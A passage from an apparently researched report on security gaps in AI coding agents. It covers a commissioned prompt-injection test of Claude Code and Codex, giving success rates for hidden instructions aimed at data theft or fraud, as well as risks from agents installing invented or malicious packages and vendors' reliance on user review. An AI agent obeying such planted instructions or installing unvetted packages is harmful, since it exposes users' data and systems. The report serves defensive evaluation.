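Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex in July 2026, in a study that Anthropic commissioned. The testers hid malicious instructions in material the agents read, and made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

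This test provides little evidence about package checks. An attempt counted as successful if it led to an outcome such as stolen data or financial fraud, and the scenarios weren't designed to test whether the agent would install an unfamiliar package. Auto mode can explain little of the result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models without it. OpenAI has also released a new version of its automatic review since the test.

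An agent that resists hidden instructions can still install a bad package. The agents in the llms.txt study followed ordinary install commands, so there was no hostile instruction to detect. A useful new comparison would test current tools, with their default settings, on the same set of missing, newly registered and known-malicious packages, and record which packages each tool installs.

### What makers leave to their users

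The documentation doesn't explain why the tools leave out a registry lookup, but it explains some other choices. GitHub lets its agent access public registries because the agent needs dependencies, and it lets teams disable validation tools because some take a long time on certain projects. Anthropic introduced auto mode partly to reduce interruptions. In their replies about HalluSquatting, both companies placed the responsibility elsewhere.

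Makers also rely on users to review the tool's work. OpenAI tells Codex users to always check the agent's output and work log, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Neither piece of guidance covers how to recognize a package name that a model invented.

Microsoft warns most explicitly that a setting for one agent may not protect another, even inside the same editor. Claude and Codex can't enforce the restrictions that a company sets centrally for Copilot in VS Code, so the editor disables both agents when those restrictions apply, unless an administrator makes an exception. A company that makes the exception has to set separate limits for each agent or put its package check in a proxy registry that all of them must use.
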